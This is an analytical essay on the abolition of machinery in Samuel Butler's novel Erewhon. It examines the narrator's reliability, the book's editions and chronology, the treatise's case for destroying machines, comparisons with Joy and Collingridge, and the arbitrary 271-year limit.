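# The abolition of machinery in Samuel Butler's Erewhon

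## The novel and the history of the ban

Butler's *Erewhon or, Over the Range*, first published in 1872, is a satirical novel about an English traveller who crosses a mountain range and finds a country that gave up most of its machinery centuries before. The country, whose name is an anagram of "nowhere", once had steam engines and railways. Then a scholar persuaded its people that machines would one day supplant the human race, and they destroyed every machine invented in the preceding 271 years and made further invention a crime. They also fought a civil war over the ban. By the time the traveller arrives, the railway station outside the capital is in ruins. He gets his first hint of the ban when a magistrate finds the watch in his pocket and looks at it with hatred.

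The ban (the destruction of the recent machines and the prohibition on new ones) takes up only a small part of the book. Three chapters near the end contain the narrator's partial translation of the "Book of the Machines", the treatise that brought the ban about. The history of the ban appears only in a page or two of chapter IX, a few more in chapter XXII, and some closing remarks in chapter XXV.

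Samuel Butler (1835–1902) was a clergyman's son who took a degree at Cambridge, declined to enter the Church, and went to New Zealand to farm sheep. According to *Erewhon (1872)*, by St John's College, Cambridge, his explorations of the South Island gave him the novel's setting. The machine chapters grew out of a letter he sent to a Christchurch newspaper in 1863. Back in London he tried to become a painter and wrote hardly anything for five years. In 1870 a friend suggested that he string his old articles together into a book, and he worked on it on Sundays.

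The plot is thin, as Butler later admitted. The narrator, unnamed in *Erewhon* but called Higgs in the sequel, is a twenty-two-year-old on a sheep station who goes looking for new pasture beyond the mountains. The Erewhonians lock him up, largely because of his watch, and teach him their language. They then send him to the capital as the guest of a rich merchant. Erewhonians treat crime as an illness and punish illness as a crime, so the merchant is recovering from embezzlement, and the authorities can punish an inventor by pretending that he has typhus. The narrator falls in love with the merchant's younger daughter, Arowhena. He also visits the Colleges of Unreason (the university), where he learns the details of the ban and a scholar gives him a reprint of the treatise behind it. When he learns that the authorities mean to prosecute him over the watch after all, he escapes with Arowhena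 in a balloon.

Butler brought the narrator back in *Erewhon Revisited* (1901), where his balloon ascent has become the founding miracle of a religion. St John's College, Cambridge, in its account of the sequel, "Erewhon Revisited (1901)", puts thirty years between the narrator's two visits. This is roughly the interval between the two books, but the figure is twenty in the sequel's full title.

### The narrator as a witness

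Everything known about the ban comes through this one man, and Butler took some trouble to make him hard to trust.

The narrator is vain. He thinks he has found the lost tribes of Israel, and on the first page he expects this discovery to give him a position that no more than fifteen or sixteen people have held since the creation of the universe. He went to the colony to get rich, conceals its location so that nobody can get to Erewhon before him, and publishes his story to attract investors. In the last chapter he proposes to raise at least £50,000, take a steamer and some guns up the river, induce the Erewhonians to come aboard or capture them, and sell their labour to the sugar-growers of Queensland. They would also receive religious instruction, to ease the shareholders' consciences. He lies easily. He tells the Queen that he needs a balloon to reason with the god of the air, and he tells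 two ships' captains different stories about where he came from.

None of this gives the narrator much reason to lie about the ban. He is more likely to have misunderstood it. He had been learning the language for less than a year when he translated the treatise, in the last days of his stay. He admits that he did not know the technical terms and that he substituted "purely English names and ideas" where he could not translate. The treatise's Victorian details, such as stokers and railway buffers, are therefore weak evidence of what Erewhonian machines were like. He hears in chapter IX that Erewhon's mechanical knowledge had been far beyond England's, yet an English engineer of 1872 would have found little in the translated text strange.

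The narrator also leaves out one stretch of the argument and several later pages because he cannot follow them, and he drops a passage on free will as obscure. He postpones translating a long classification of machines into genera and species and never returns to it. He says that part alone was far longer than everything he translated, so readers have well under half of the treatise. They cannot check what he omitted because he threw the original out of the balloon to stay in the air for another ten minutes.

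The narrator's sources for the history were imperfect. He got the account in chapter IX from graduates of the Colleges of Unreason who called on him at inns during his journey to the capital, when he had been learning the language for about three months. Their main subject had been hypothetics, the study of impossible contingencies, and they had all had to pass examinations in Inconsistency and Evasion to get their degrees. The fuller account in chapter XXII dates from his stay at the Colleges several months later, where he met the country's most learned antiquary on mechanical subjects. He knew the language better by then, but he warns in the same chapter that he was rarely sure what the men he met there really meant.

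### The editions of 1872 and 1901

Most people now read a different text of Butler's *Erewhon, or, Over the range* from the one that appeared in 1872. Trübner & Co. published the first edition anonymously at the end of March that year, after Chapman & Hall had rejected the manuscript. It sold out in about three weeks. Butler made corrections and added a few passages for the second edition in June, and announced his "fixed intention never to touch the work again".

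Butler revised *Erewhon* again in 1901 for a commercial reason. Its copyright had little more than twelve years left, and substantial new material would secure a fresh term. In the *Preface to the Revised Edition* he says he would gladly have cut forty or fifty pages but had to add about sixty instead, for which he blames the copyright laws. He hoped that only the best critics would be able to tell where the new material had been added.

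Chapters XXVI and XXVII tell how the Erewhonians, long before they abolished machines, banned the eating of meat and then came close to banning vegetables. The bibliographic entry *Erewhon, or, Over the Range* at Author Wars, which draws on the science-fiction historians Brian Aldiss and David Wingrove, lists both chapters as additions of 1901. A database entry is weak evidence by itself, but Butler's preface supports it for chapter XXVII. In that chapter, he says, he gave an Erewhonian philosopher the outline of a theory he had published in 1877, to which his early writing on machines had "ultimately" led him. If both chapters are new, Butler must also have changed the start of chapter XXVIII, where the narrator mentions the extracts in "the last five chapters".

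These two chapters account for only part of the sixty pages. They fill seventeen pages of the Shrewsbury Edition of Butler's *Erewhon, or Over the Range* (1923), which reprints the 1901 text in a larger format. That equals about twenty-three pages of the 1901 printing, so more than thirty pages of new writing must be spread through the rest of the book.

In 1901 Butler added two passages that bear on the ban. In chapter XXVI the narrator makes his harshest remark about it, that the Erewhonians "cut their throats in the matter of machinery". Butler was then in his mid-sixties, looking back at a joke from his thirties. In chapter XXVII the narrator decides that parts of the treatise were "obviously inspired" by the philosopher who had argued for the rights of vegetables, a source the treatise did not have in the 1872 edition.

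### The order of events

According to the three chapters taken together, Erewhonian machinery was advancing very fast when a professor of hypothetics published the treatise, which argued that people should check the machines while they still could. One writer seriously tried to answer it and lost the argument. The country accepted the principle, then wrangled for several years over how far back the destruction should reach before settling on 271 years. It then destroyed the machines from that period and prohibited new inventions and improvements.

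The ban plunged the country into deep misery, and a movement to reverse it nearly succeeded. Civil war between the machinists, who wanted the machines back, and the anti-machinists lasted many years and reportedly killed half the population. The anti-machinists won, stamped out all opposition, wrecked the more complicated machines, and burned the engineers' workshops and all books on mechanics. Long afterward, about two hundred years before the narrator's arrival, passions had cooled so far that nobody sane would have thought of bringing the machines back. Antiquaries then began to search for the fragments as historical curiosities and write treatises on what each had been for.

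The three chapters do not quite agree, most plainly about the date. In chapter IX the narrator learns that the treatise appeared about four hundred years before his visit, but in chapter XXII he puts the revolution some five hundred years back. He seems to have been in Erewhon in about 1870, since the Franco-Prussian War broke out while he was out of reach of news, so the date is near either 1470 or 1370. The discrepancy affects one of the story's more interesting subjects, how long people can keep up the feeling behind a prohibition. If the feeling against machines died down around 1670, it had lasted about two centuries on the chapter IX date and about three on the chapter XXII date.

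The date in chapter XXII comes from the better informant, but one calculation slightly favours chapter IX. Counting back four hundred years and then another 271 from 1870 gives 1199, and on his first full day in the country the narrator guesses that the Erewhonians are about as advanced as Europeans of the twelfth or thirteenth century. The match is probably luck, since a people who had railways in 1470 were presumably not at Europe's level in 1199.

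The novel also gives two versions of the rule. In chapter IX the Erewhonians destroy all machinery that "had not been in use" for more than 271 years, while in chapter XXV they destroy the inventions *discovered* in the preceding 271 years. The two tests give the same answer for most machines, but they differ for a device invented three hundred years before the ban and first adopted a century later, which would be destroyed under chapter IX and kept under chapter XXV. The chapter XXV version, based on the age of the invention, is the safer one to use because that chapter is where the narrator describes the bargaining in any detail.

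It is unclear whether the machines were destroyed before or after the civil war. Chapter XXV explicitly puts the destruction first, after a period of wrangling, and says "then came the reactionary civil wars". Chapter XXII begins the same way, with the change causing misery and the misery causing a reaction. A paragraph later, though, "the victors" wreck the machines and burn the books, which implies that the war was already over. The anti-machinists also used every known improvement in weaponry during the fighting, and the two sides produced several new weapons, which would have been difficult in a country that had already scrapped its recent machinery.

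The simplest way to reconcile these passages is to suppose two rounds of destruction. The first took place under the agreed limit, and the second, more thorough one came after the victory and was aimed at whatever people had hidden, rebuilt or newly made for the war. Butler never says this, but it fits nearly everything he wrote and keeps the sequence that two of the chapters support, in which the war was a revolt against a ban already in force. If the destruction came only after the war, the story would instead be about a winning side imposing its programme on a beaten enemy.

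The missing century is more likely a slip than a deliberate choice. In the preface to the second edition, Butler admits that the book contains "not a few" inconsistencies and jokingly blames the Erewhonians, who were "really a very difficult people to understand". He built the novel out of pieces written years apart, and his memory for dates was imprecise. In 1901 he recalled that his second newspaper article on machines had come out shortly after the first, but Henry Festing Jones, his biographer and co-editor of the Shrewsbury Edition, dates it to July 1865, two years after the first.

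Butler drew up a chronology. Jones found it among the papers of R. A. Streatfeild, Butler's literary executor, gave it to the British Museum, and printed a facsimile in the Shrewsbury Edition under the title "Dates of events mentioned in 'Erewhon' and 'Erewhon Revisited'". That handwritten page is the place to start in working out which century Butler had in mind. Without it, "four or five hundred years" is the most exact date available for the ban.

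### A later word for it

The narrator speaks of a revolution and of the destruction of machinery. The modern word for what the Erewhonians did is relinquishment, which comes from Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems and its chief scientist at the time. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in April 2000, Joy argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might prove too dangerous to develop. The only realistic alternative he saw was relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of such technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

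Joy's term "relinquishment" can be applied to Erewhon only in retrospect, although he does quote from George Dyson's *Darwin Among the Machines*, which takes its title from Butler's newspaper letter of 1863. Joy was writing mainly about things nobody had yet built, whereas the Erewhonians not only gave up the pursuit of knowledge, as he recommended, but also tore up a working railway.

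## The argument for destroying machines before they are dangerous

In chapter XXIII of *Erewhon*, the professor who wrote the treatise fears the "extraordinary rapidity" with which machines are turning into something else, not any machine of his own day. He admits that the machines he wants to destroy are "in themselves harmless".

He scatters his case for acting on this fear through three chapters, among digressions on potatoes, oysters and the fertilisation of clover. Put in order, it goes roughly like this:

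1. No existing machine is dangerous.
2. Machines improve far faster than people, animals or plants do, and there is no visible limit to their improvement.
3. Machines could one day become conscious and reproduce themselves, so they could become a higher form of life than humans.
4. People already depend on machines and depend on them more every year, so giving them up will hurt more the longer people wait.
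5. Machines will gain the upper hand so gradually that nothing will ever shock people into resisting.
6. It would be worse for machines to surpass humanity than for people to suffer now.
7. People should therefore stop all mechanical progress at once and destroy the more advanced machines, harmless as they are.

The professor spends most of his pages on the third step, but the case for haste rests on the fourth and fifth. Someone could agree that machines may one day surpass humanity and still propose to wait until a machine does something alarming. The professor answers that by then people will be unable to do without machines, and that the alarming event will never come. Atmore (2014), in *Notes on the argument-structure of Samuel Butler's 'Book of the machines'*, numbers the arguments differently because he is more interested in minds than in policy, but he too considers dependence the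 central point. On his reading, people once tolerated machines for as long as the machines were useful, but will soon depend on the machines' tolerance to survive.

People come to depend on machines in two ways. First, steam power has allowed the population to grow, and the extra people cannot live without it. The professor compares suddenly withdrawing it to doubling the population without adding any food, and he expects anarchy. Second, anyone who neglects machines or makes do with inferior ones falls behind competitors, so nobody can safely give them up alone. This is a good reason to abolish machines by law rather than rely on private abstinence, and the professor could have made more of it.

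The fullest statement of the fifth step, that bondage will "steal upon us noiselessly", comes from the professor's opponents. They mean it as a comfort, since nobody will mind a change that nobody notices. The professor himself makes the same point more briefly when he writes that the servant "glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". Both sides expect the change to be gradual and disagree only about whether that is good.

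### Why destroy machines and not just stop improving them?

The first six steps do not quite lead to the seventh. If the danger lies in how fast machines improve, a ban on improvement would deal with it, and people could keep the machines they had. At first the professor asks only for such a ban, to "nip the mischief in the bud". A few pages later he suggests that the more advanced machines may also have to be destroyed, but he does not explain why.

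His point that machines make the parts of other machines suggests one reason to destroy even harmless ones, since a country that kept its workshops would keep the means of starting again. In chapter XXIV he gives a separate reason, that dependence is already a kind of subjection. He argues that people should destroy every machine they can possibly do without, or the machines will tyrannise over them still more. He also asks how many men spend their whole lives, "from the cradle to the grave", tending machines by night and day. If that is bondage, machines are already doing harm, which is hard to square with his admission that existing machines are harmless.

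Human dependence on machines also limits how many he can propose to destroy. He imagines that every machine vanishes at once, down to the last knife, lever and rag of clothing, along with all machine-made food and all knowledge of mechanical laws. Humanity would be left as if naked on a desert island and would die out "in six weeks". A few survivors might linger, but within a year or two they would be worse than monkeys. He concludes that nobody can propose to abolish machinery altogether.

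Butler had been less moderate in his newspaper letter of 1863, reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces*, where he called for the destruction of "every machine of every sort" and a return to the primeval condition of the race. If anyone objected that this was impossible, Butler argued that the impossibility proved people were already slaves. The professor agrees that people cannot live without machines but treats this as a reason to compromise, which makes his proposal one that a government could adopt.

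The compromise weakens his argument. People depend on knives and clothes far more than on railways, so if dependence is tyranny, the oldest tools, which he spares, are the most tyrannical. He also cannot say that old tools are a different sort of thing, because he has already argued that an eggshell is as much a machine as an egg-cup and asked who can draw any line at all. In the end he resorts to a date and proposes to destroy the improvements of the last three hundred years. He thinks people can trust themselves to deal with whatever remains, but he gives no reason, and the machines he fears developed from the ones he would keep.

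### The professor's replies to his critics

The most natural objection is that machines exist to serve people. A machine that stops being useful goes out of production, so machines can only develop in ways that suit their owners. The professor replies that people have less control than this suggests. An owner who replaces an old engine with a better one has helped engines to improve, and an owner who refuses to do so loses to his competitors. Machines therefore "serve that they may rule". He also points to the many colliers, stokers and coal merchants who keep engines fuelled, and suspects that more people may already be tending machinery than tending other people.

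The professor's point about competition is strong, but the number of people who tend machines proves little. Shepherds spend their lives tending sheep, and this does not put the sheep in control. The professor also leaves out the people who own the machines. If a stoker stops shovelling, the railway company sacks him. Much of what the professor calls bondage to machines looks like ordinary dependence on an employer. Atmore notes that Butler treats the machinery question as a matter of theology, whereas most of his contemporaries treated it as one of social relations.

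The professor spends only one sentence on some people's view that human moral influence will keep the machines in order. He does not think it will ever be safe to put much trust in the moral sense of a machine.

The professor spends more effort on the objection that someone can always switch the machine off. An engine on its rails has to go, but its driver can stop it whenever he pleases. The professor answers that the driver can only *please* to stop it at the points his masters have fixed, or when something blocks the line. He obeys them because they give him food and warmth, much as the engine runs because he gives it coal and water. Being able to stop a machine is therefore little protection if everyone who can do so also has reasons not to.

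This reply rests on a general claim that all human action is determined. Neill (2014), in *The Machinate Literary Animal*, finds that this claim fits awkwardly with a programme for changing the future by wrecking machines. The professor's partial defence is that people exert themselves only when they believe that results follow reliably from causes. Nobody would throw water on a burning house if they were unsure of its effect. A determinist can therefore urge people to act without contradicting himself, because the urging is one of the causes. But if food, wages and habit prevent every driver from stopping his engine, it is not obvious why they would let a whole country stop all its engines at once. The Erewhonians did stop theirs, so in the novel, at least, these pressures were weaker than the professor supposed.

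He says less about time. His critics doubt that the takeover will come in ten thousand years, or even in ten times that, and ask whether it is wise to worry about anything so remote. He never answers them directly, and he could hardly claim that the danger is near, because he looks twenty thousand or a hundred thousand years ahead in his own examples. He can only claim that people will lose the chance to act easily long before the danger arrives. This position is coherent, but it needs an argument that they will lose the power to withdraw within decades or centuries. Otherwise they could study the problem for a century and use up only one per cent of ten thousand years. The only support he offers is his remarks on steam and population.

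### Pride and welfare

The critics' last argument is that people would benefit even if the machines took over. The machines would still need people to help produce and educate their young and to look after sick machines, so they would treat people as people treat their horses and dogs. Humans would be better fed and clothed than they are now, and the critics think it would be foolish to refuse these benefits merely because the machines would gain more. Butler had expressed much the same view in his own voice in 1863, when he predicted that humans would probably be better off under the "beneficent rule" of the machines.

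The professor replies that he has nothing in common with people who can argue like this. He is horrified by the thought that anything could surpass his race. If he believed that even one of his ancestors a million years ago had been another kind of being, he would lose all self-respect and interest in life, and he feels the same about his descendants. He appeals to pride in the species and does not answer the welfare argument, since he neither denies that domesticated humans would be comfortable nor predicts that the machines would treat them badly.

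This pride also conflicts with the professor's own argument. His treatise opens with consciousness arising on a cooling ball of rock, and in chapter XXIV he writes that chance and change have moulded the human body over "many millions of years". He uses evolution to show that machines might surpass humans, but then says that he could not bear to believe in it. Neill observes that the professor recoils both from the prospect of being surpassed and from the nonhuman ancestry his own evidence points to. A reader who accepts that ancestry may wonder why being surpassed would be so much worse.

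Pride still has some weight as a reason, since people accept real hardship to avoid being ruled, even by rulers who would feed them well. But the appeal works only on those who already share the feeling. The professor expects that nearly everyone will share it and that the country will therefore act, and in the novel he is right. This expectation is fairly consistent with his belief that people will drift into subjection without protest. A change spread over thousands of years doesn't offend anyone's pride at any particular moment, but a book that describes the whole change at once could offend everyone's.

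The professor overlooked a better reply to his critics, who promise comfort only for as long as people remain "profitable to the machines". He has spent two chapters predicting machines that will hear without human ears, feed themselves and perhaps reproduce without human help. Such machines would have no use for stokers or nurses, so the promise would no longer hold. He already had every premise he needed for this argument about welfare.

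### The machine as a limb

The one writer who seriously tried to answer the treatise argued that machines are detached human limbs. Other animals keep all their limbs attached, but a human being is a "machinate mammal" with some limbs close at hand and others hundreds of miles away. On this view, a spade lengthens the forearm, a notebook holds part of the memory, and a train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once.

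If he is right that machines are parts of the human body, the professor was wrong to treat humans and machines as two parties, one of which could encroach on the other. Atmore calls this error, on this view, a category mistake. A country that destroyed its railways would be cutting off its own feet.

The reply that machines are limbs shifts the burden of proof to those who want a ban, though it does not rule out every ban, since amputation is sometimes the right treatment. A surgeon needs to find something wrong with the particular leg, and the professor has conceded that nothing is wrong with any of the machines he wants to destroy. The reply also counts against the ban on invention. In the 1865 article that supplied it, Butler argued that people advance faster than ants and bees because they keep adding new limbs, and that a civilisation that stops inventing them becomes fixed.

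The critic's claim that machines are limbs is more convincing for a spade, which does nothing until somebody picks it up, than for a steam engine with a governor, which regulates its own speed. The professor was worried about machines that would do far more on their own. His critic declares that being a limb is "the be all and end all of machinery", which is what the professor denies about the machines of the future.

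The critic also concedes a good deal, and his book would have given voters little reassurance about machines. He fears that machines will make people's powers so equal that those of inferior physique will survive and pass on their defects, until the human body is a useless remnant attached to a mechanism. He even specifies how much particular inventions will contribute to the body's destruction. Neill adds that the critic seems untroubled that only the richest people will own a full set of limbs, and that he treats the deference of the poor as natural respect for a higher organism.

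The narrator does not explain why the professor won the argument. Butler later recalled that when he was writing the novel he preferred the losing view, that machines are best seen as limbs. He said he gave it only a couple of pages because he had lost his copy of the article and found the other view more amusing. The Erewhonians' verdict is therefore poor evidence that the professor's argument was better. In a letter to Charles Darwin in May 1872, Butler wrote that he had meant to show "how easy it is to be plausible".

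### Collingridge's dilemma

A century later David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the difficulty that the professor was trying to escape. As *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) explains it, people can easily control a technology in its early stages, but they do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow". According to the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*, this happens because a technology's effects only become evident as people deploy it on a large scale and build it into their economy. This widespread use also makes the technology hard to remove.

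The professor understands half of this well. He describes an example of the later difficulty, which Collingridge called entrenchment, in his account of steam and population in chapter XXV. Collingridge also described a "hedging circle", in which planners expand the energy supply because they expect demand to grow, consumers adjust to the larger supply, and the forecast comes true. The professor has something similar in mind when he complains that reliance on steam has "betrayed" people into multiplying.

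He is much weaker on the problem of early ignorance. He has no observation of a machine harming or ruling anyone against their wishes, so he relies on analogies with molluscs, clover and the early reptiles. These can show that a takeover is conceivable, but not how likely it is. Collingridge thought that such early knowledge was usually unavailable, but he drew a different practical conclusion. *The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980) advised decision-makers to put less effort into predicting a technology's effects and more into preserving their ability to change course. According to Genus and Stirling, this meant keeping several options open, preferring small units to large ones, choosing projects with low fixed costs, and watching a technology for errors after its adoption.

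In Erewhon such a policy might have kept horses and hand looms at work beside the steam engines, so that the country could later give up steam without collapse. It would also have counted against destroying machines, because a ban can be a mistake too, and Collingridge's test is how hard a mistake is to correct. Rebuilding a destroyed railway would be harder than lifting a ban on new engines, which the government could do the following year.

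The professor could reply that Collingridge relies on people noticing when something has gone wrong, and that with machines they will not notice. Collingridge's own work gives this some support. Genus and Stirling report his view that competition dulls the critical ability of influential people, and that experts attached to an entrenched technology shield it from criticism. They also report that his critics accused him of separating technology too sharply from society, which is close to what the limbs writer said about the professor. Collingridge answered that the story of technology obviously includes its social and institutional side.

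### What waiting costs

A numerical example, not taken from the novel, helps show which parts of the argument matter. Suppose that banning machines now would cause a loss of 100 units, and that banning them later would cause a loss of 300 because people would depend on them more. Suppose also that by waiting the country would learn for certain whether the danger is real, and would ban machines only if it needed to. If the chance of danger is *p*, the loss from acting now is 100 whatever happens, and the average loss from waiting is 300 × *p*. Waiting has the lower average loss as long as *p* is below one third. At a 20% chance of danger, that loss is 60.

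Growing dependence on machines is therefore not enough to justify banning them early. Unless the danger is fairly likely, the country will probably never need a ban, so it does better to wait even if delay would make a ban three times as harmful.

The result changes if the country might wait too long. If there is a 10% chance that a late ban proves impossible, and the loss in that case is 10,000, then the average loss from waiting when the danger is real is 0.9 × 300 + 0.1 × 10,000, or 1,270. At a 20% chance of danger, the expected loss from waiting is a fifth of that, or 254, which is much larger than the loss from acting now. Acting now is better at any chance of danger above about 8%. Of the 254, 200 comes from the 2% chance that the danger is real and nobody can stop it.

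This is the best version of the professor's case, and it does not require certainty. With the other numbers unchanged, acting now is the better choice if the chance that a late ban would be impossible is even slightly above 2%. Collingridge's approach could make waiting the better choice again. If keeping the horses and hand looms cut that chance from 10% to 1%, the average loss from waiting would fall to about 79, so waiting would be better as long as these precautions added less than about 20 to the loss.

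The professor argues carefully for only one of these inputs, the increasing difficulty of giving up machines. He never estimates the chance of danger, but shows that conscious machines are possible and then writes as if they would be built.

He also assumes that people would learn very little by waiting. If they learned nothing, waiting would be pointless, since they would face the same decision later at three times the loss. But his own evidence suggests that they could learn something. He cites the growing number of people who tend machines and the appearance of engines that oil and regulate themselves, and a worried government could track both.

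The figure of 10,000 depends on his pride. Someone who expected to be comfortable under the machines might put the loss at almost nothing, and in the example, acting now is worthwhile only if the loss exceeds 2,300. The example also counts a distant loss in full, as the professor does. If people discounted the future by only 0.1 per cent a year, a loss of 10,000 in ten thousand years would count as less than half a unit today.

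Finally, the professor assumes that an early ban would work. Suppose it had a 10% chance of failing, and that if the danger was real, nobody could stop it after that. The expected loss from acting now would be the original 100 plus 200 for the risk of failure, or 300 in total, compared with 254 for waiting. On these numbers, the early ban is better than waiting only if its chance of holding is above about 92%. It would also have to hold for as long as machines could become dangerous, which by the professor's own estimate might be a hundred thousand years.

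## How the 271-year limit was chosen

In the closing lines of his treatise, the professor admits that he would have liked to destroy five hundred years of inventions, but he asks for only the last three hundred because he knows he has to compromise. "Less than this will be insufficient," he adds. The Erewhonians then argued for several years and agreed on 271.

The country therefore adopted a limit that was too low in the view of the man who had persuaded it to act. But he gave no reason for his own figure. He was also a poor negotiator, since he told his opponents in one sentence what he wanted and what he would accept.

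According to chapter XXV, the parties argued for several years over whether to save "a certain kind of mangle which was much in use among washerwomen". They finally ruled that it was dangerous and agreed on 271 years, which was just long enough to include the mangle among the inventions to be destroyed.

### The washerwomen's mangle

A mangle is a machine for pressing laundry. The old box mangle was a heavy frame holding a box of rocks, which often weighed more than 400 pounds, according to the US National Park Service's *Cold Roller Mangle*. A laundress wound damp sheets around wooden rollers beneath the box, and one or two people cranked it back and forth until the linen was smooth. The smaller upright mangle, familiar in England by Butler's time, also needed no engine, since someone turned its two rollers by hand to squeeze the cloth between them.

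The Erewhonian mangle must have been about 270 years old, since the limit only just covered it. The professor's three hundred years would also have covered it, so its defenders had to get the limit down to 270 or so. Butler does not describe the offers, but the bargaining would have ended at 271 if the professor's followers gave way a year at a time and stopped when the next concession would have saved the mangle. On this reading, they got the mangle destroyed, and their opponents saved the inventions that were between 271 and 300 years old.

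In *Death by Mangle*, Gillott (2011) explains Butler's choice of a mangle by looking at Victorian novels and magazines, where a mangle is often all that keeps a poor woman out of the workhouse. In George Eliot's "Janet's Repentance", a woman who has to sell her mangle loses her living. Betty Higden in Dickens's *Our Mutual Friend*, who is terrified of the workhouse, has a large mangle in her small cottage. Poverty is a crime in Erewhon, so the authorities would take away a washerwoman's livelihood and could then punish her for having none. Gillott concludes that Butler was commenting on the New Poor Law of 1834, which forced the English poor into workhouses. This is plausible, because Butler did not have to mention the washerwomen.

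Gillott also finds a eugenic meaning in the passage, which is harder to accept. Turning a mangle was work for people who could do little else, such as Betty's helper Sloppy or the inmates of the Earlswood asylum, and abolishing the mangle would have removed them from the competition for survival. Gillott thinks Butler shared this aim. But in the novel, the writer who fears that machines will preserve "persons of inferior physique" is the one who answered the treatise and lost the argument. Nobody in Erewhon gives this fear as a reason for condemning the mangle. Butler may simply have chosen the least frightening machine he could think of, for the comic contrast between the country's alarm about the future of the steam engine and its years of argument over a laundry machine.

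The treatise contains a test that would have saved the mangle. In chapter XXIV the professor says that the main cause for alarm is that many machines now have "stomachs of their own". A steam engine burns its own coal, whereas a spade works only because the man who digs with it has eaten bread and meat. A hand-turned mangle likewise depends on the food the washerwoman eats, so it belongs with the spade. The narrator does not report why the Erewhonians ruled otherwise.

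The harm to the washerwomen may have been smaller than Gillott supposes. The dispute concerned only "a certain kind" of mangle, which suggests that older kinds remained legal. A washerwoman could perhaps have gone back to one of those and worked more slowly.

### The rule applied to real inventions

The Erewhonian rule sorts machines by when they were invented, regardless of what they do. Age is of some use as a rough guide to danger, since newer machines tend to be more complicated and the professor most feared what the newest ones might become. But a country that relies on age will destroy some harmless new machines and keep some troubling old ones.

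Real dates show how often this happens. If England had adopted the rule in 1872, when the novel came out, the cutoff would have been 1601. For a country adopting it in 2026, the cutoff would be 1755. Several of the dates below are approximate.

| Invention | Date | Rule adopted in 1872 | Rule adopted in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing with movable type in Europe | about 1450 | Kept | Kept |
| Watch | early 1500s | Kept | Kept |
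| Stocking frame | 1589 | Kept | Kept |
| Box mangle | probably 1600s | Probably destroyed | Kept |
| Telescope | 1608 | Destroyed | Kept |
| Newcomen's steam engine | 1712 | Destroyed | Kept |
| Spinning jenny | about 1764 | Destroyed | Destroyed |
| Watt's steam engine | patented 1769 | Destroyed | Destroyed |

If the English had applied the 271-year limit in 1872, they would have given up machines invented after 1601. They would have lost the telescope, which dates from 1608, even though it does nothing until somebody looks through it. They would have kept the stocking frame, an intricate knitting machine that the Luddites smashed in 1811. They would also have kept the ancient lathe, a serious omission for anyone who shares the professor's worry that machines make the parts of other machines, since lathes are used to do exactly that.

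His preferred figures would have added few machines to the list of those destroyed. A limit of three hundred years would have moved the cutoff to 1572 and added only the stocking frame. A limit of five hundred years would have moved it to 1372 and also added the printing press and the watch.

The results are stranger if the limit is counted back from 2026. Thomas Newcomen's engine, which pumped water out of mines, would survive by more than forty years, although it burned coal and so had the kind of stomach that alarmed the professor. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny would miss the limit by about nine years and be destroyed, even though a spinner worked it by hand.

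A ban on machines invented in the 271 years before 1872 would have allowed English watches, since German craftsmen were making watches early in the sixteenth century. But the narrator's watch is contraband in Erewhon. This is probably because the Erewhonians counted back from the date of their own ban, and their first watch was made less than 271 years before it. Two countries with the same fears could therefore pass the same law and ban different machines.

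The watch is old enough to be allowed, however, only if all watches count as the same invention. The professor asked for the destruction of all recent *improvements*, and a watch of the 1860s would almost certainly have contained a balance spring, which dates from 1675. If his rule had applied in London, an official who read it literally could have confiscated the narrator's watch there.

Mangles are even harder to date. The oldest known mangle board, which people pushed by hand over cloth wound on a pin, is Norwegian and dates from 1444. The box mangle probably came two centuries later, and the first geared upright mangle in Britain appeared in about 1850. The English word appears in John Florio's dictionary of 1598, where it means a press for giving cloth a gloss. That is three years before the 1601 cutoff, so the washerwomen's defenders could have cited it as evidence that the mangle was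 old enough to keep. The closeness of the dates is accidental, but it makes several years of wrangling easier to believe.

The professor had more or less predicted this trouble. "Who can draw the line?" he asks about consciousness in chapter XXIII, and then, "Who can draw any line?" In his long classification of machines, he found connecting links between types that seemed to have little in common. If machines shade into one another, any line between harmful and harmless kinds will separate closely related machines. A date avoids this problem, but the same connecting links make it difficult to say when a particular machine began. By choosing a date, the Erewhonians replaced a question about danger with one about history, which they could at least try to settle with evidence.

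The Erewhonians must also have tied the limit to a fixed calendar year. The ban was four or five hundred years old when the narrator visited, so every broken engine in the museums was well over 271 years old. If the limit had moved forward each year, all of them would have become legal again. In England, a moving limit would have allowed people to build Newcomen engines, which date from 1712, from 1983 onward.

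### Rules and standards

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, as with a speed limit. A court decides what a standard requires afterwards, as with a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Rules usually take more work to write and standards more work to apply, so a rule is the better choice when the same question will come up many times. However, a rule will cover some harmless cases and leave out some harmful ones.

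The Erewhonians used both a standard and a rule. They first applied a standard, asking whether the mangle was dangerous, and took years to reach a verdict on that one machine. The professor's catalogue of types was very long, so they could hardly have judged the rest in the same way. They turned the verdict on the mangle into a rule for every other machine. After that, an official needed to know only a machine's age, and its owner could work out the verdict in advance.

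A better reason to avoid a standard was that the professor had conceded that existing machines were harmless. If the law had condemned only dangerous machines, every owner could have quoted the treatise in his own defence. Under the 271-year limit, an owner could dispute his machine's age, but he could not save it by arguing that it had never hurt anyone.

The rule did not have to be so crude. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, treats how precise a law is as separate from when its content is decided. The Erewhonians could have written a more detailed rule in advance, such as one exempting recent machines that ran on human muscle. That would have saved the mangle and, in England, the spinning jenny. But each exemption would have given the owners of other machines something to argue for, and the Erewhonians, who had just spent years arguing over the mangle, may not have had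 the patience.

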